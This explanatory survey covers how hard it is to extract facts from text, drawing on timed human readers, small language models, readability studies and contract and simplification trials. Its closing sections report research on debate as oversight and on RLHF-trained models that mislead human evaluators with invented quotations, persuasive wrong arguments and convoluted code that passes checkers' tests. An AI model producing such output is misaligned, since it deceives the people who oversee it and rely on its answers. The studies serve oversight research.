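# Measuring how hard it is to extract information from a text, with time-limited people, smaller language models and readability scores

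## What it means for information to be costly to extract

Extraction cost is the time or computation a given kind of reader needs to get a specified piece of information from a text with a specified accuracy. It is separate from whether the text is true or complete. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they rely on proxies: the accuracy of people reading under a time limit, the accuracy of small language models (programs trained to predict text) answering questions about the document, and readability scores computed from the wording.

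Suppose a bank writes to its customers: "From 1 March this account will cost £12 a month unless you keep at least £1,500 in it." Suppose instead that it sends a fourteen-page revision of its terms. Page 2 applies a Maintenance Charge to Tier B accounts from the Effective Date. Page 5 defines Tier B as any account whose balance falls below the Threshold. The Threshold is on page 9, the amount of the charge is in a schedule at the back, and the Effective Date is in the covering letter. A customer who puts these five passages together learns the same information as one who reads the one-sentence notice.

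A fact-checker would find nothing false in either version. Someone checking for completeness would list what a customer needs to know (the fee, the date, the minimum balance) and find that each item follows from both. The versions differ in how much work they leave to the customer, which neither check measures.

Under the "buried facts" doctrine in American securities law, as Judge Rosenn set it out for a US appeals court in 2001, a disclosure is inadequate if its presentation conceals or obscures the information. The doctrine covers facts hidden in a voluminous document and facts disclosed so piecemeal that a reasonable shareholder would miss how they fit together. Rosenn cited a prospectus that promised shareholders "similar" voting rights at the start but indicated on its second-to-last page that those rights would shrink substantially. In the case before it, the court found that the facts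 were not buried, because the company had described the disputed stock plan in a letter to shareholders and in a note to its annual report. The test relies on a judge's sense of what a reasonable reader would notice, and it doesn't measure how hard the information is to extract.

Economists have come closer to treating the difficulty as a quantity. Bloomfield (2002), in *The "incomplete revelation hypothesis" and financial reporting*, proposed that market prices reflect a statistic less completely when it is more costly to extract from public data. Jin, Luca and Martin (2018), in *Complex Disclosure*, produced the effect in a laboratory. A sender had to report a secret number from 1 to 10 truthfully, but could have the computer present it as a string of up to 20 integers that summed to it. A receiver then had 60 seconds to name the number. Every report contained all the information needed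 to do so. The average error was 0.24 when the report was a single number and 1.28 when it was a string of 20. Excluding rounds in which time ran out and the computer guessed at random, the error for strings of 20 was 1.01. Senders chose the complexity themselves and used it mostly for low numbers, which confounds the comparison somewhat, but the direction of the effect is clear.

### Absent facts and buried facts

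A fact is absent from a text if readers who have the text answer questions about it no better than readers who don't, however long they read. A fact is buried if readers can find it but take much longer than they would with a plain version.

Berzak, Malmaud and Levy (2020), in *STARC*, tested how well a language model answers questions when the information it needs is missing from the text. They wrote 486 multiple-choice questions about paragraphs from *Guardian* articles and marked, for each question, the "critical span" holding the information needed to answer it. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, got 86.0% right with the whole paragraph. With the critical span deleted it got 41.1%, not far above the 37.2% it got with no paragraph. With only the critical span it got 87.3%, so the surrounding sentences lowered its score by about one point. These paragraphs were little more than a hundred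 words long. The surrounding text would have to be longer, or the reader weaker, to make the information much harder to find.

Whether a fact counts as buried or absent therefore depends on who is reading. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put this dependence into mathematics. Their example is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In Shannon's classical information theory the messages carry a lot of information about the opponent's plans, because a reader with unlimited computation could decrypt them. To anyone else they are close to worthless. So Xu and colleagues fix a set $V$ of prediction methods that the reader is able to use. They define $H_V(Y|X)$ as the lowest average surprise about the answer $Y$ that any method in $V$ can achieve after seeing $X$, where surprise means the negative logarithm of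 the probability given to the true answer. The usable information is the drop in surprise that the text brings:

$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y|\varnothing) - H_V(Y|X)$$

Here $\varnothing$ stands for having no text. If $V$ contains every possible method, the formula gives Shannon's mutual information, and the bank's two letters carry the same amount of information about the fee. The amounts differ if $V$ contains only what a customer can do in a minute. Processing can also create usable information, for example by decrypting a message or condensing fourteen pages to a line, whereas the classical theory rules out creating information this way. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same premise in a theory of what models can learn from data. A short program can generate the output of a good pseudorandom number generator, yet that output looks like pure noise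 to any observer with realistic computing power who lacks the key.

### From accuracy to cost

To turn this into a measurement, an experimenter first picks the key facts, the pieces of information a reader ought to be able to get from the text, and writes a set of questions $Q$ about them. Then comes a reader class $R$, such as native-speaking adults or one named small model, and a budget $b$, which is the limit on the reader: seconds for a person, tokens (words or pieces of words) or model size for a model. Let $A(T,Q,R,b)$ be the share of questions that such readers answer correctly from text $T$ within that budget. The extraction cost is the smallest budget at which accuracy reaches a chosen threshold $\alpha$:

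$$C(T) = \min\{\,b : A(T,Q,R,b) \geq \alpha\,\}$$

Some facts are hard in any wording, so the raw cost is a weak measure of the writing. The excess cost, $C(T) - C(T_0)$, is the cost of the text $T$ minus the cost of a plain version $T_0$ with the same content.

Guessing complicates the accuracy figure. Suppose a reader has really found the answer to a fraction $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest, with a success rate of $c$. Accuracy is then $A = k + (1-k)c$, and solving for $k$ gives the chance-corrected accuracy:

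$$k = \frac{A - c}{1 - c}$$

Pure guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 1. The formula assumes that a reader who hasn't found the fact is guessing, which isn't always true. A reader who has half understood a passage may rule out two options and do better than $c$, while one who has misread it can do worse and get a negative score.

The table applies this to the bank's two letters. All the numbers are invented. The questions have four options, so $c$ is 0.25.

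| Time allowed | One-line notice: accuracy | One-line notice: corrected | Fourteen pages: accuracy | Fourteen pages: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| 20 seconds | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| 45 seconds | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| 90 seconds | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 180 seconds | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 360 seconds | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

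An excess cost is of little use without its threshold, because the two change together. At a threshold of 0.80 corrected accuracy, readers need 20 seconds with the notice and 180 with the fourteen pages, an excess of 160 seconds. At a threshold of 0.50, the excess is 80 seconds. At 0.95, readers of the long version never reach the threshold within the time budgets tested, so the excess can't be calculated.

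The gap in accuracy between the letters also depends on the time limit. An experimenter who allowed 45 seconds would report a very large gap (0.92 against 0.28), and one who allowed six minutes would report almost none. Both results would be correct, but each measures accuracy at a single time limit, whereas excess cost is the distance between the two curves along the time axis at the chosen threshold. Tracing a whole curve takes a lot of work, partly because a person who has read a letter once can't read it fresh under a different limit, so every limit needs new people. A study with a single time limit can show that one text is harder than another for those readers, but not how many more seconds they would need to reach the threshold.

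### The control conditions

An accuracy figure from a time-limited or otherwise limited reader means little without three comparisons.

One control is a run without the text, because people and models both bring knowledge to a question, and badly written options can reveal the answer. When Berzak and colleagues asked people to guess without the paragraph, they got about 32% right, where blind chance was 25%. On RACE, an older set of questions from school examinations, RoBERTa got 47.1% right with no passage. The rate also varies widely between question sets. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that four small models answering without the passage got between 2% and 6% right on SQuAD 1.1, where the reader has to supply a phrase, and between 36% and 61% on BoolQ, where the answer is yes or no. The rate for a new document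 therefore has to be measured with the same readers and the same questions.

Researchers use accuracy without the text in different ways. *RECON* (2026), a test of how AI systems reason over long records, used it to filter questions. Three models tried all 1,604 questions with no documents, and *RECON* dropped the 190 that at least two of them got right. Säuberli and Clematide (2024), in *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items*, subtract it from accuracy with the text. They call the difference "text informativity", and it is closely related to the usable information of Xu and colleagues. On human-written questions about German news stories, text informativity was 0.29 for people and 0.27 for the model GPT-4. GPT-4 was more accurate than people both with and without the text, but the subtraction removed most of that advantage.

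A third option is to use the no-text accuracy as the $c$ in the chance correction, which can change the score a lot. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) contains four-option questions about articles of roughly 5,000 tokens. The best model tested in the paper scored 55.4% with excerpts from the article and 43.3% with only the question and the options. Correcting for blind chance (25%) gives 0.41, while correcting for the model's accuracy without the article gives 0.21, which is the better figure if the aim is to measure the text.

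Next, a test with no time limit shows whether the questions have findable answers. Pang and colleagues had three new people answer each of 367 questions, on a random sample of 20 articles, with unlimited time. The majority answer was right 93.5% of the time, so hurried readers of such articles fail mostly because of the time limit. RACE would support that inference much less well, because all three judges agreed that 18.3% of its questions had no single correct answer, compared with 3.4% of the questions from Berzak and colleagues.

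The last control is the plain version, which is needed to compute the excess cost. It is also the hardest to get right. The *Guardian* paragraphs come in an original version and one that professional editors simplified for language learners, and every question can be answered from both. But the editors shortened the text as well as rephrasing it. Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025), in *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, count an average of 120 words per paragraph in the originals and 97 in the simplified texts. "The same content" here therefore means the same answers to the chosen questions, and some of any excess cost will come from reading more words.

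### Three families of proxy

Tests with time-limited readers fix the text, the questions and the time allowed, such as 45 seconds per question on a long article. They are the most direct proxy because the readers are people. But they don't measure how the same readers would do with more or less time, and effort, skill and background knowledge still vary between readers. They are also slow and expensive. Pang and colleagues paid $9.10 per question for writing and checking.

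Readability scores use a fixed rule and need no readers once the rule is built. The traditional formulas combine features such as word length and sentence length, with weights fitted to people's results on comprehension tests. These scores don't depend on which fact the reader wants or where it is in the document. If the bank wrote its fourteen pages in short words and short sentences, they would be rated easy even though the fee would still be split into five pieces.

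Testing with a weaker model reader, meaning a language model less capable than the one that wrote the text, keeps the reader constant. The same model can answer the same questions about a thousand documents without fatigue or memory of earlier ones. Because it processes every word it is given, these tests miss difficulties specific to people, such as skimming and losing track of the argument in a long document.

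A language model assigns a probability to each token that might come next in a text. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections, which are adjusted during training on a very large set of examples. Model size is the number of weights. The models in the studies above have between 70 million and 70 billion, and larger models are generally more capable and more expensive to run. But size is only a rough measure of ability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), recent gains have come increasingly from later stages of training and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from size alone. Size makes most sense as a budget within one family of models with similar training.

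In reinforcement learning, one kind of later training, the model produces an output, a person or a program scores it, and the training procedure shifts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. If the score depends only on the final answer, the procedure doesn't directly reward writing that is easy to follow. This matters for reasoning traces, the text that many current models write before they answer. A trace can run to many pages, and a reader who wants to know how the model got its answer has to extract that from the trace. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) measures the transfer utility of traces, which is whether a weaker model can use a trace to reach the correct answer.

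## Experiments on how well people extract facts from documents

To answer a question from a document, a reader has to find the right passage and understand it. An experiment that gives readers a long article and a short time limit mainly tests whether they can find the passage, while one that keeps a short excerpt in view mainly tests whether they understand it. Taking the text away before asking the questions also tests memory.

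### Forty-five seconds with a long article

Pang and colleagues built QuALITY to test language models on long documents. They wanted questions that nobody could answer by skimming, so they gave readers a time limit to find out which questions met that standard. The results also show how much people can get out of a long article in under a minute.

Twenty-two freelance writers, most of them with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching, read the articles in full and wrote ten four-option questions for each. Pang and colleagues then gave a qualifying test to 148 people on Mechanical Turk, a website for paid piecework, and recruited 45 of them as readers. In the timed task, which they call speed validation, readers could look at a question and its options for as long as they liked before pressing a button to reveal the article. The article disappeared after 40 seconds, and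 readers had five more seconds to choose an answer.

The instructions encouraged people to skim, to search for keywords with the browser's find function, and to guess, since a right answer earned 20 cents and there was no penalty for a wrong one. A blank counted as wrong. Five people answered each question. The ten questions in a session came from ten different articles, so readers couldn't use what they learned from one question to answer another. One of the ten was a catch question that an attentive reader could answer in the time allowed, such as who spoke a particular line.

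| Condition | Accuracy | Corrected for guessing (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Writers' questions, first round, 45 seconds | 39.5% | 0.19 |
| Writers' questions, all rounds, 45 seconds | 48.2% | 0.31 |
| Writers' questions, last round, 45 seconds | 58.4% | 0.45 |
| Catch questions, 45 seconds | 83.8% | 0.78 |
| Writers' questions, no time limit | 91.2% | 0.88 |

The score on the catch questions rules out the idea that people were clicking at random. The untimed figure in the table is the average for individual readers. It makes a fairer comparison with the timed scores than the majority-vote figure of 93.5%, which hides individual slips. (It is slightly flattering all the same, because those readers' answers helped to settle which option counted as correct.)

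The score of 48.2% is low partly because Pang and colleagues paid the question writers a bonus of $1.20 for each sound question that most of the timed readers got wrong. The writers also received feedback after every round on how to write more such questions. The score therefore doesn't measure the share of an ordinary article that a hurried reader picks up.

People in the timed task did not have time to read the whole article. Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies and put the average silent reading rate for English non-fiction at 238 words per minute. At that rate, a person reads about 160 words in 40 seconds, while a typical QuALITY article has around 4,000 words and would take 17 minutes. Even at 650 words per minute, which Ronald Carver estimated for people scanning a page for particular words, a reader would cover only about a tenth of the article.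 The people who succeeded must mostly have chosen good search terms or guessed well from the options.

That fits with the rise in accuracy from 39.5% to 58.4% over the rounds. Pang and colleagues think the readers were developing new search strategies, which is plausible because the writers were trying to make the questions harder over the same period. But the team also dropped 11 readers for low accuracy, most of them after the first or second round, and this would have raised the average by itself. If practice explains most of the rise, an experienced searcher gets more than twice as much from the same kind of article as a new searcher does, so a description of the reader class should include practice at the task.

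A question went into the hard subset if most of the five timed readers got it wrong, which happened for 3,360 of the 6,737 questions that passed the untimed check. With only five readers, this rule is noisy. If none of them could find the answer and all guessed, three or more would still be right about 10% of the time, and the question would count as easy.

A reader may fail a hard question within 45 seconds for reasons other than the time needed to find the answer. Untimed readers also did worse on the hard questions (89.1% by majority vote, against 97.0% on the easy ones), so some were hard to understand as well as hard to find answers for. Untimed readers judged that 26.1% of the hard questions needed at least a third of the article, against 21.7% of the easy ones, a small difference. The best model given only the question and options scored 43.3% on the full set but 38.2% on the hard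 subset, so the options of hard questions probably contained fewer clues to the answer.

QuALITY also has no plain versions of its articles. Of the questions about stories from Project Gutenberg, mostly science fiction, 54.7% were hard, compared with 40.0% of those about articles from the magazine *Slate*. This difference could come from the writing or from the questions people write about each kind of text.

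### The same contract in two wordings

In a study published in 2022, Eric Martínez, Francis Mollica and Edward Gibson tested how well people understand and recall contracts when the content stays the same and only the wording changes. They compared about 3.5 million words of contracts with newspapers, film scripts and other kinds of writing to find the features that set legal language apart. They then gave 184 people excerpts with and without those features. Both comprehension and recall were significantly lower for the legal wording, according to JD Supra, a legal commentary site.

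Center-embedding, which means putting one clause in the middle of another, hurt readers' performance most. MIT News' *Objection* reproduces one of the study's examples, a sentence about payments by a company. It begins "In the event that any payment or benefit by the Company", then gives a 22-word definition of "Total Payments" before the verb, "would be subject to excise tax". The reader has to remember the unfinished clause while reading the definition. The plainer version finishes the clause first and puts the definition into separate sentences. It is four words longer than the original, so the improvement can't be due to a shorter text.

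Uncommon words also made the text somewhat harder to understand and remember. Readers did better with "tenant" and "landlord" than with "lessee" and "lessor". Passive verbs and capital letters, which are also much more common in contracts than elsewhere, had no detectable effect.

The follow-up put the same tasks to 105 American lawyers. MIT News' *Even lawyers don't like legalese* gives the recall scores for both groups:

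| Readers | Recall, legal wording | Recall, plain wording |
|---|---|---|
| Non-lawyers | about 38% | 45 to 50% |
| Lawyers | about 45% | over 50% |

The lawyers also understood the plain version better. I find the diagonal the most useful part of the table for measurement.

Lawyers who read the legal wording recalled about as much as non-lawyers who read the plain wording, so for these excerpts, a plain rewrite improved non-lawyers' recall roughly as much as legal training would have.

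Recall scores need no correction for guessing, because there are no options to guess from. But they are an imperfect measure of understanding, because people can understand a clause and forget it a minute later, or repeat its words without understanding them. In *What did I sign?* (Martínez, Mollica and colleagues, 2021), readers with more language experience understood contract excerpts better than readers with less, but they didn't remember more. The study also found no evidence that the harm from legal wording depended on experience, for either understanding or recall.

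In *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese*, on Adams Drafting, Ken Adams, who wrote a manual on drafting contracts, criticizes one pair of extracts from the study of lawyers. He considered the legal version a caricature. It used the word "scienter", which he found in only 13 of the contracts that companies had filed with the American securities regulator over 60 days, whereas "negligence" appeared in 3,742. He thought the "simple" version was still legalese. Caricaturing the legal version would exaggerate the gap between the two, while leaving legalese in the simple version would shrink it. Using unaltered passages from real contracts and having an experienced drafter write the plain versions would fix both problems.

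His objection is weaker against the result on center-embedding, because real legal texts use it often. *Even Laypeople Use Legalese* (Martínez, Mollica and Gibson, 2024) reports that it is about twice as common in contracts and federal legislation as in other writing. The study also asked 80 people without legal training to write laws against crimes and tour guides' descriptions of such laws. The same people embedded more clauses in the laws, which suggests that the content doesn't require the structure.

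### Simplified texts, with and without the page in view

A much larger trial at Google tested texts simplified by a language model. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Flash simplify 31 excerpts from six subject areas while trying to keep all their information. For each excerpt, the researchers wrote two questions with five options each, without having seen the simplified version. They report 4,563 participants, but their breakdown by subject adds up to 4,813.

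Each participant read texts from one subject, and the researchers screened out anyone with a background in it. They randomly assigned the rest to six groups. Three groups could look back at the text while answering, and the other three could not. In each set of three, one group read the original, one read the simplified version and one read both.

When people could see the text while answering, their accuracy was 44.3% with the original and 48.2% with the simplified version, a gain of 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). Corrected for chance accuracy of 20%, the scores are 0.30 and 0.35. Taking the text away lowered accuracy by up to about nine points for both versions, but the gain from simplifying stayed at about four. People therefore probably understood the simplified texts better on the first reading, because a gain that came only from looking up answers more easily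 should have disappeared once they could no longer see the text.

All these scores are low. The participants got more than half the questions wrong with a short excerpt in front of them, whereas the untimed readers of QuALITY got 91% right on far longer texts. The difference probably comes more from the people than from the texts. Pang and colleagues selected their readers with a test and paid them for correct answers. Guidroz and colleagues used a survey platform, and they suspect that its users had an incentive to finish quickly. Random assignment keeps the comparison between versions fair, but the accuracy figures may understate how much people could get from these texts.

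The gain also varied widely by topic. It was 14.6 points for biomedical articles from the database PubMed, 5.5 for finance, 3.8 for aerospace and computer science, and 3.5 for law. The law figure is well below the 7 to 12 points that non-lawyers gained in the contract experiments. Google's legal texts were real documents, so the smaller gain is consistent with Adams's claim about exaggerated extracts, but the studies also differed in their readers and in what they measured.

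Gains tended to be larger on questions that few people had answered correctly from the original text. Some of that pattern would appear even if simplification did nothing, because a question that one group happened to do badly on will usually get more correct answers from another group. But chance can't explain the largest gains. About 130 people in each group answered each PubMed question, so chance alone would rarely move a score by more than about 12 points, and the three largest gains were 38, 28 and 28 points.

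The question with the 38-point gain asked what happens to the lungs in a disease that combines scarring with emphysema. The original passage ends with "gas exchange is impaired"; the rewrite has "the lungs cannot exchange gases properly" and also explains emphysema and fibrosis, which lengthened the passage from about 90 words to about 115. At an average reading speed, the extra words take six seconds. Guidroz and colleagues report accuracy but not reading time, so their trial shows that people got more information from the simplified texts, but not that they got it faster. Under a tight time limit, a longer simplified text could lose some of its advantage.

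Participants also rated how easy they found the questions on a five-point scale. The simplified texts raised the rating by 0.33 points, and this improvement was more consistent across subjects than the improvement in accuracy. Confidence followed the same pattern, and Guidroz and colleagues conclude that confidence is a poor proxy for comprehension. Similarly, in an earlier trial of simplified health texts, *Evaluation of an online text simplification editor using manual and automated metrics*, readers rated the simplified versions as easier but did about equally well with either version on an overview question (80% with the original, 83% with the simplified text) and on a general one (71% and 70%).

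### What a time limit measures

A simple model shows why a single timed score is hard to interpret. Suppose a reader takes $s$ seconds to locate the right passage, which is $w$ words long, and reads at $r$ words per second. Let $u$ be the probability of understanding the passage after reading it. The chance-corrected accuracy within a budget of $b$ seconds is then

$$k(b) = u \cdot P\left(s + \frac{w}{r} \leq b\right)$$

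A corrected accuracy of 0.31 could mean that every reader reaches the passage and 31% understand it, or that 31% reach it in time and all of those understand it. More time would help only in the second case. The text needs clearer sentences in the first case and better headings or a different order in the second.

An untimed run separates the two, because readers with no time limit all reach the passage, so $k$ equals $u$. For QuALITY, that gives a $u$ of about 0.88. Dividing 0.31 by 0.88 gives 0.35, so by this estimate the timed readers reached the right passage, or enough of it, for about a third of the questions. Recording eye movements could check this estimate directly.

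People understand a passage less well when they read it in a hurry, contrary to the model's assumption. In *Hierarchical resource rationality explains human reading behaviour*, Bai, Jin and colleagues (2026) recorded people reading English texts under time pressure. As the pressure increased, the readers skipped more words, reread less often, and did worse on both multiple-choice questions and free recall.

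This trade-off between speed and accuracy is well established, and is a central finding of *So Much to Read, So Little Time*, a review of research on speed reading. The exceptions occur when people read slowly. *Reading Speed, Comprehension and Eye Movements While Reading Japanese Novels* describes an early experiment in which people retained more at 150 words per minute than at 300, but also later work in which mild time pressure improved comprehension, apparently because people tried harder. If so, an untimed run with bored participants can underestimate $u$.

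Slowing people down also doesn't guarantee that they take in more. *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026) compared several ways of presenting a privacy policy before a six-question quiz. Readers who went through the policy at a controlled pace, in sections with short summaries, got 52% right at the first attempt, the same as readers given the plain text. Readers who saw the full policy and then an illustrated recap of its key terms were more likely to reach 80% than the paced group.

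Whether a test should include searching depends on its purpose. In a pilot, Guidroz and colleagues found that long texts could turn a comprehension task into a retrieval task, so they shortened the texts. That was sensible for a study of wording. Shortening the bank's fourteen pages would remove the difficulty worth measuring, which is finding all the information about the fee. The sentences may be clear enough, but that information is spread across five places.

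### Choosing the limit and controlling for the reader

A clear text and an obscure one get nearly the same score if the time limit is so short that almost everyone fails (a floor effect) or so long that almost everyone succeeds (a ceiling effect). The first round of QuALITY was close to the floor, with a corrected accuracy of 0.19, and the untimed run was close to the ceiling. A pilot with a few readers can find time limits between these extremes. Testing several limits is better still, because it also shows at which limit the scores for the two texts begin to differ.

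Reading rates are a starting point for setting a time limit, but they vary a lot. Brysbaert estimates that most adults read English non-fiction at between 175 and 300 words per minute. If readers have four minutes for a 1,000-word document, someone reading 300 words per minute finishes 40 seconds early, while someone reading 175 has 300 words left. If the faster readers happen to get the plain version, it will look better than it is.

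Random assignment to large groups evens out differences between readers, as in the Google trial. A study with fewer people can use a crossover design, in which every participant reads some texts in the original and others in simplified form, so that each person is compared with themselves. *Improving Reading in Adolescents and Adults With High-Functioning Autism* used this design. Its 153 adults averaged 12.0 correct answers out of 18 on the original texts and 13.3 on the simplified ones, a difference smaller than the standard deviation between adults (about 3.4). A study with two separate groups of 35 people each would probably have missed it.

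Differences in prior knowledge can look like an effect of the text, even when people are assigned to groups at random. In the trial of simplified health texts, 78% of the people who read the simplified version got one true-or-false item right afterwards, against 52% of those who read the original. Before reading, the scores on the same item were 59% and 33%, so both groups improved by 19 points and the 26-point gap was there from the start. Screening out experts, as Guidroz and colleagues did, reduces the problem but wouldn't have caught this difference.

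The readers of QuALITY seem to have improved a lot with practice, so experiments need to control for it. Experimenters can give everyone the same practice beforehand and mix the two versions of the text evenly through the session, so that people aren't more practiced when they search one version than the other. They can also switch off the browser's find function if they want to measure reading rather than keyword search.

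The wording of the questions can also favour one version of the text. If a question repeats a phrase from the simplified version, people who read that version can match the words without understanding the question or the text. *Comparative Evaluation of Text and Audio Simplification* (2025), a replication of the health-text trial, used questions whose language appeared in neither version. Pang and colleagues checked for a similar shortcut in QuALITY by always picking the option that shared the most words with the article. This method answered 26.6% of the questions correctly, barely better than chance.

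## Experiments on people checking AI answers under a time limit

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot about the bank's fourteen pages. It replies that she won't have to pay the new fee, and gives three sentences of argument and a quotation from page 5. She now has to decide whether to believe this answer instead of finding one herself. The argument may help her find the passage that settles the question, but it may also convince her when the answer is wrong.

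Researchers score this kind of task by the error rate, the share of answers that people misjudge by accepting a wrong one or rejecting a right one. They also report the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that people accept. People with a low error rate may still miss most of the wrong answers. If a chatbot is right nine times out of ten, someone who accepts every answer has an error rate of only 10% but a false positive rate of 100%.

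A simple model separates the effect of clear writing from the effect of persuasive writing. Suppose a reader has a probability $k$ of finding the deciding evidence within the time limit, and always judges correctly after finding it. Otherwise she accepts the answer with probability $a$, whether it is right or wrong. If $h$ is the share of right answers she accepts and $f$ is her false positive rate, then

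$$h = k + (1-k)a, \qquad f = (1-k)a$$

Subtracting gives $k = h - f$, and then $a = f/(1-k)$. The value $k$ plays the same role as chance-corrected accuracy in question answering, and it falls when the evidence takes longer to extract. A confident tone or an invented quotation can raise $a$ without making the evidence easier to find.

The false positive rate depends on both $k$ and $a$. If exactly half the answers are right, the error rate is $(1-k)/2$, which doesn't depend on $a$. This formula holds only if arguments for right and wrong answers are equally persuasive.

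### An argument for each side, in 90 seconds

AI safety researchers have proposed debate as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a person decides between them. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test that used human writers in place of the models.

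The questions came from QuALITY, a dataset about long articles, and were cut down to the right option and one tempting wrong one. Fourteen writers wrote arguments of up to 500 characters for the options they were assigned, and picked one to three snippets of the article as evidence for each. Each time a judge chose the option a writer had argued for, the writer earned a bonus of 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong. The judges were 194 people on Mechanical Turk, who had 90 seconds with the article and then 30 more to settle on an answer.

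| What the judges saw | Accuracy, across three groups of questions | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Article only | 62.5 to 70.2% | 69 seconds |
| Article and snippets | 72.3 to 74.0% | 54 seconds |
| Article, snippets and arguments | 67.7 to 71.7% | 57 seconds |

Judges gave more right answers in less time with the snippets, as should happen if snippets make information easier to extract. Adding the arguments didn't improve the results further. Of the 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they ignored the arguments because they didn't trust them. Ten extra words in the argument for an option raised the chance of a judge choosing it by about 1.2 percentage points, although arguments for right answers were no longer than those for wrong ones.

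In a pilot, raising the limit from 60 to 120 seconds made almost no difference. So a slightly longer limit wouldn't have made the arguments helpful, but ten minutes might have. Parrish and colleagues suspected that the debaters needed a chance to answer each other, so they added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), but accuracy still didn't improve.

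Later experiments have used language models as judges, with mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that adding a critic helped in three of five model pairings on code and logic puzzles. In those three, the false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points, and a single critique gave most of the benefit. They also note that debate's advantage on QuALITY in earlier work shrank when the judge could see the passage, so part of the benefit probably came from the evidence debaters retrieved. The snippets in the 2022 experiment are also evidence for this.

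### Arguments from models trained for approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model's score depends on how highly people rate its output. Because collecting ratings is slow, developers usually train a second program, the reward model, to predict them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to catch.

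For the reading task, a small model chose between two answers to a QuALITY question and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it with two reward models. One, the task-specific reward, imitated people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY stories. The other, the general reward, imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two models. For the programming task, another small model earned a reward when its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. A pilot had shown that people also check programs with a couple of simple tests.

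The human evaluators then judged outputs for 250 questions per dataset, without knowing whether the model had written them before or after training. For reading, 35 people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes per question with the article on screen. For programming, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. No evaluator saw the same question twice. Evaluators rated their confidence that each output was correct, and Wen and colleagues counted anything above 50% as acceptance, so being unsure about a right answer counted as an error.

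| Task and reward | Error rate before training | Error rate after | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it raised how often people approved their answers. Approval of the reading answers rose by 6.0 percentage points with the task-specific reward and 9.4 with the general one, and approval of the programs rose by 14.3.

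Both before and after training, about half the reading answers were right, so $k$ is roughly one minus twice the error rate. With the general reward, $k$ fell from 0.18 to 0.04. If people had remained as willing to accept answers they couldn't check, this fall would have raised the false positive rate from 46.7% to about 55%. The rate rose to 70.2%, which suggests that the arguments became more persuasive as well as less useful for checking. This split between the two effects is rough, because the false positive rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

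With the task-specific reward, people's error rate was 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Difficulty extracting information from the text can't explain this, because at worst it would leave people guessing. They must have found the arguments for wrong answers more convincing than the arguments for right ones, though the margin over 50% is modest for 250 questions.

The evaluators' comments are consistent with this. Before training, the reading model invented evidence that was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and its arguments sometimes contradicted themselves. After training, it still invented quotations and statistics, but they looked authoritative and its arguments stayed consistent.

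For the programs, the information itself seems to have become harder to extract. The trained model used fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators gave up on following the code and relied on their own tests. In one pair of wrong programs, the trained model's version passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The original model's version passed 58.3% of the official tests, and its clearer layout made the error easy to find.

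The error rate rose for 71% of individual evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, so a few unusually gullible evaluators don't explain the results. People didn't try less hard either. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), and in the reading task they used the full three minutes for both versions. Because everyone reached the limit in the reading task, response time can't measure how hard the answers were to check there.

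Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, as a comparison. Accuracy then improved, and the false positive rate rose much less.

### The dispute over the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work and found serious faults in the training code. They describe the faults in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), on the blog track of the ICLR machine learning conference.

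The reward models for the reading task scored a question, two options and an argument without the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was right. The language model received only the opening of each story because the code cut the text off at 482 tokens. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the cut stories with the full ones, it judged that 86 to 88% of them lacked the information needed to answer. For those stories, the language model could only guess and then argue for its guess. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

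The programming task had a milder version of the problem. About 35% of the prompts exceeded the length limit and were cut off at the end, and the model could write at most 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the output limit may have encouraged dense code, which would explain some of the loss in readability.

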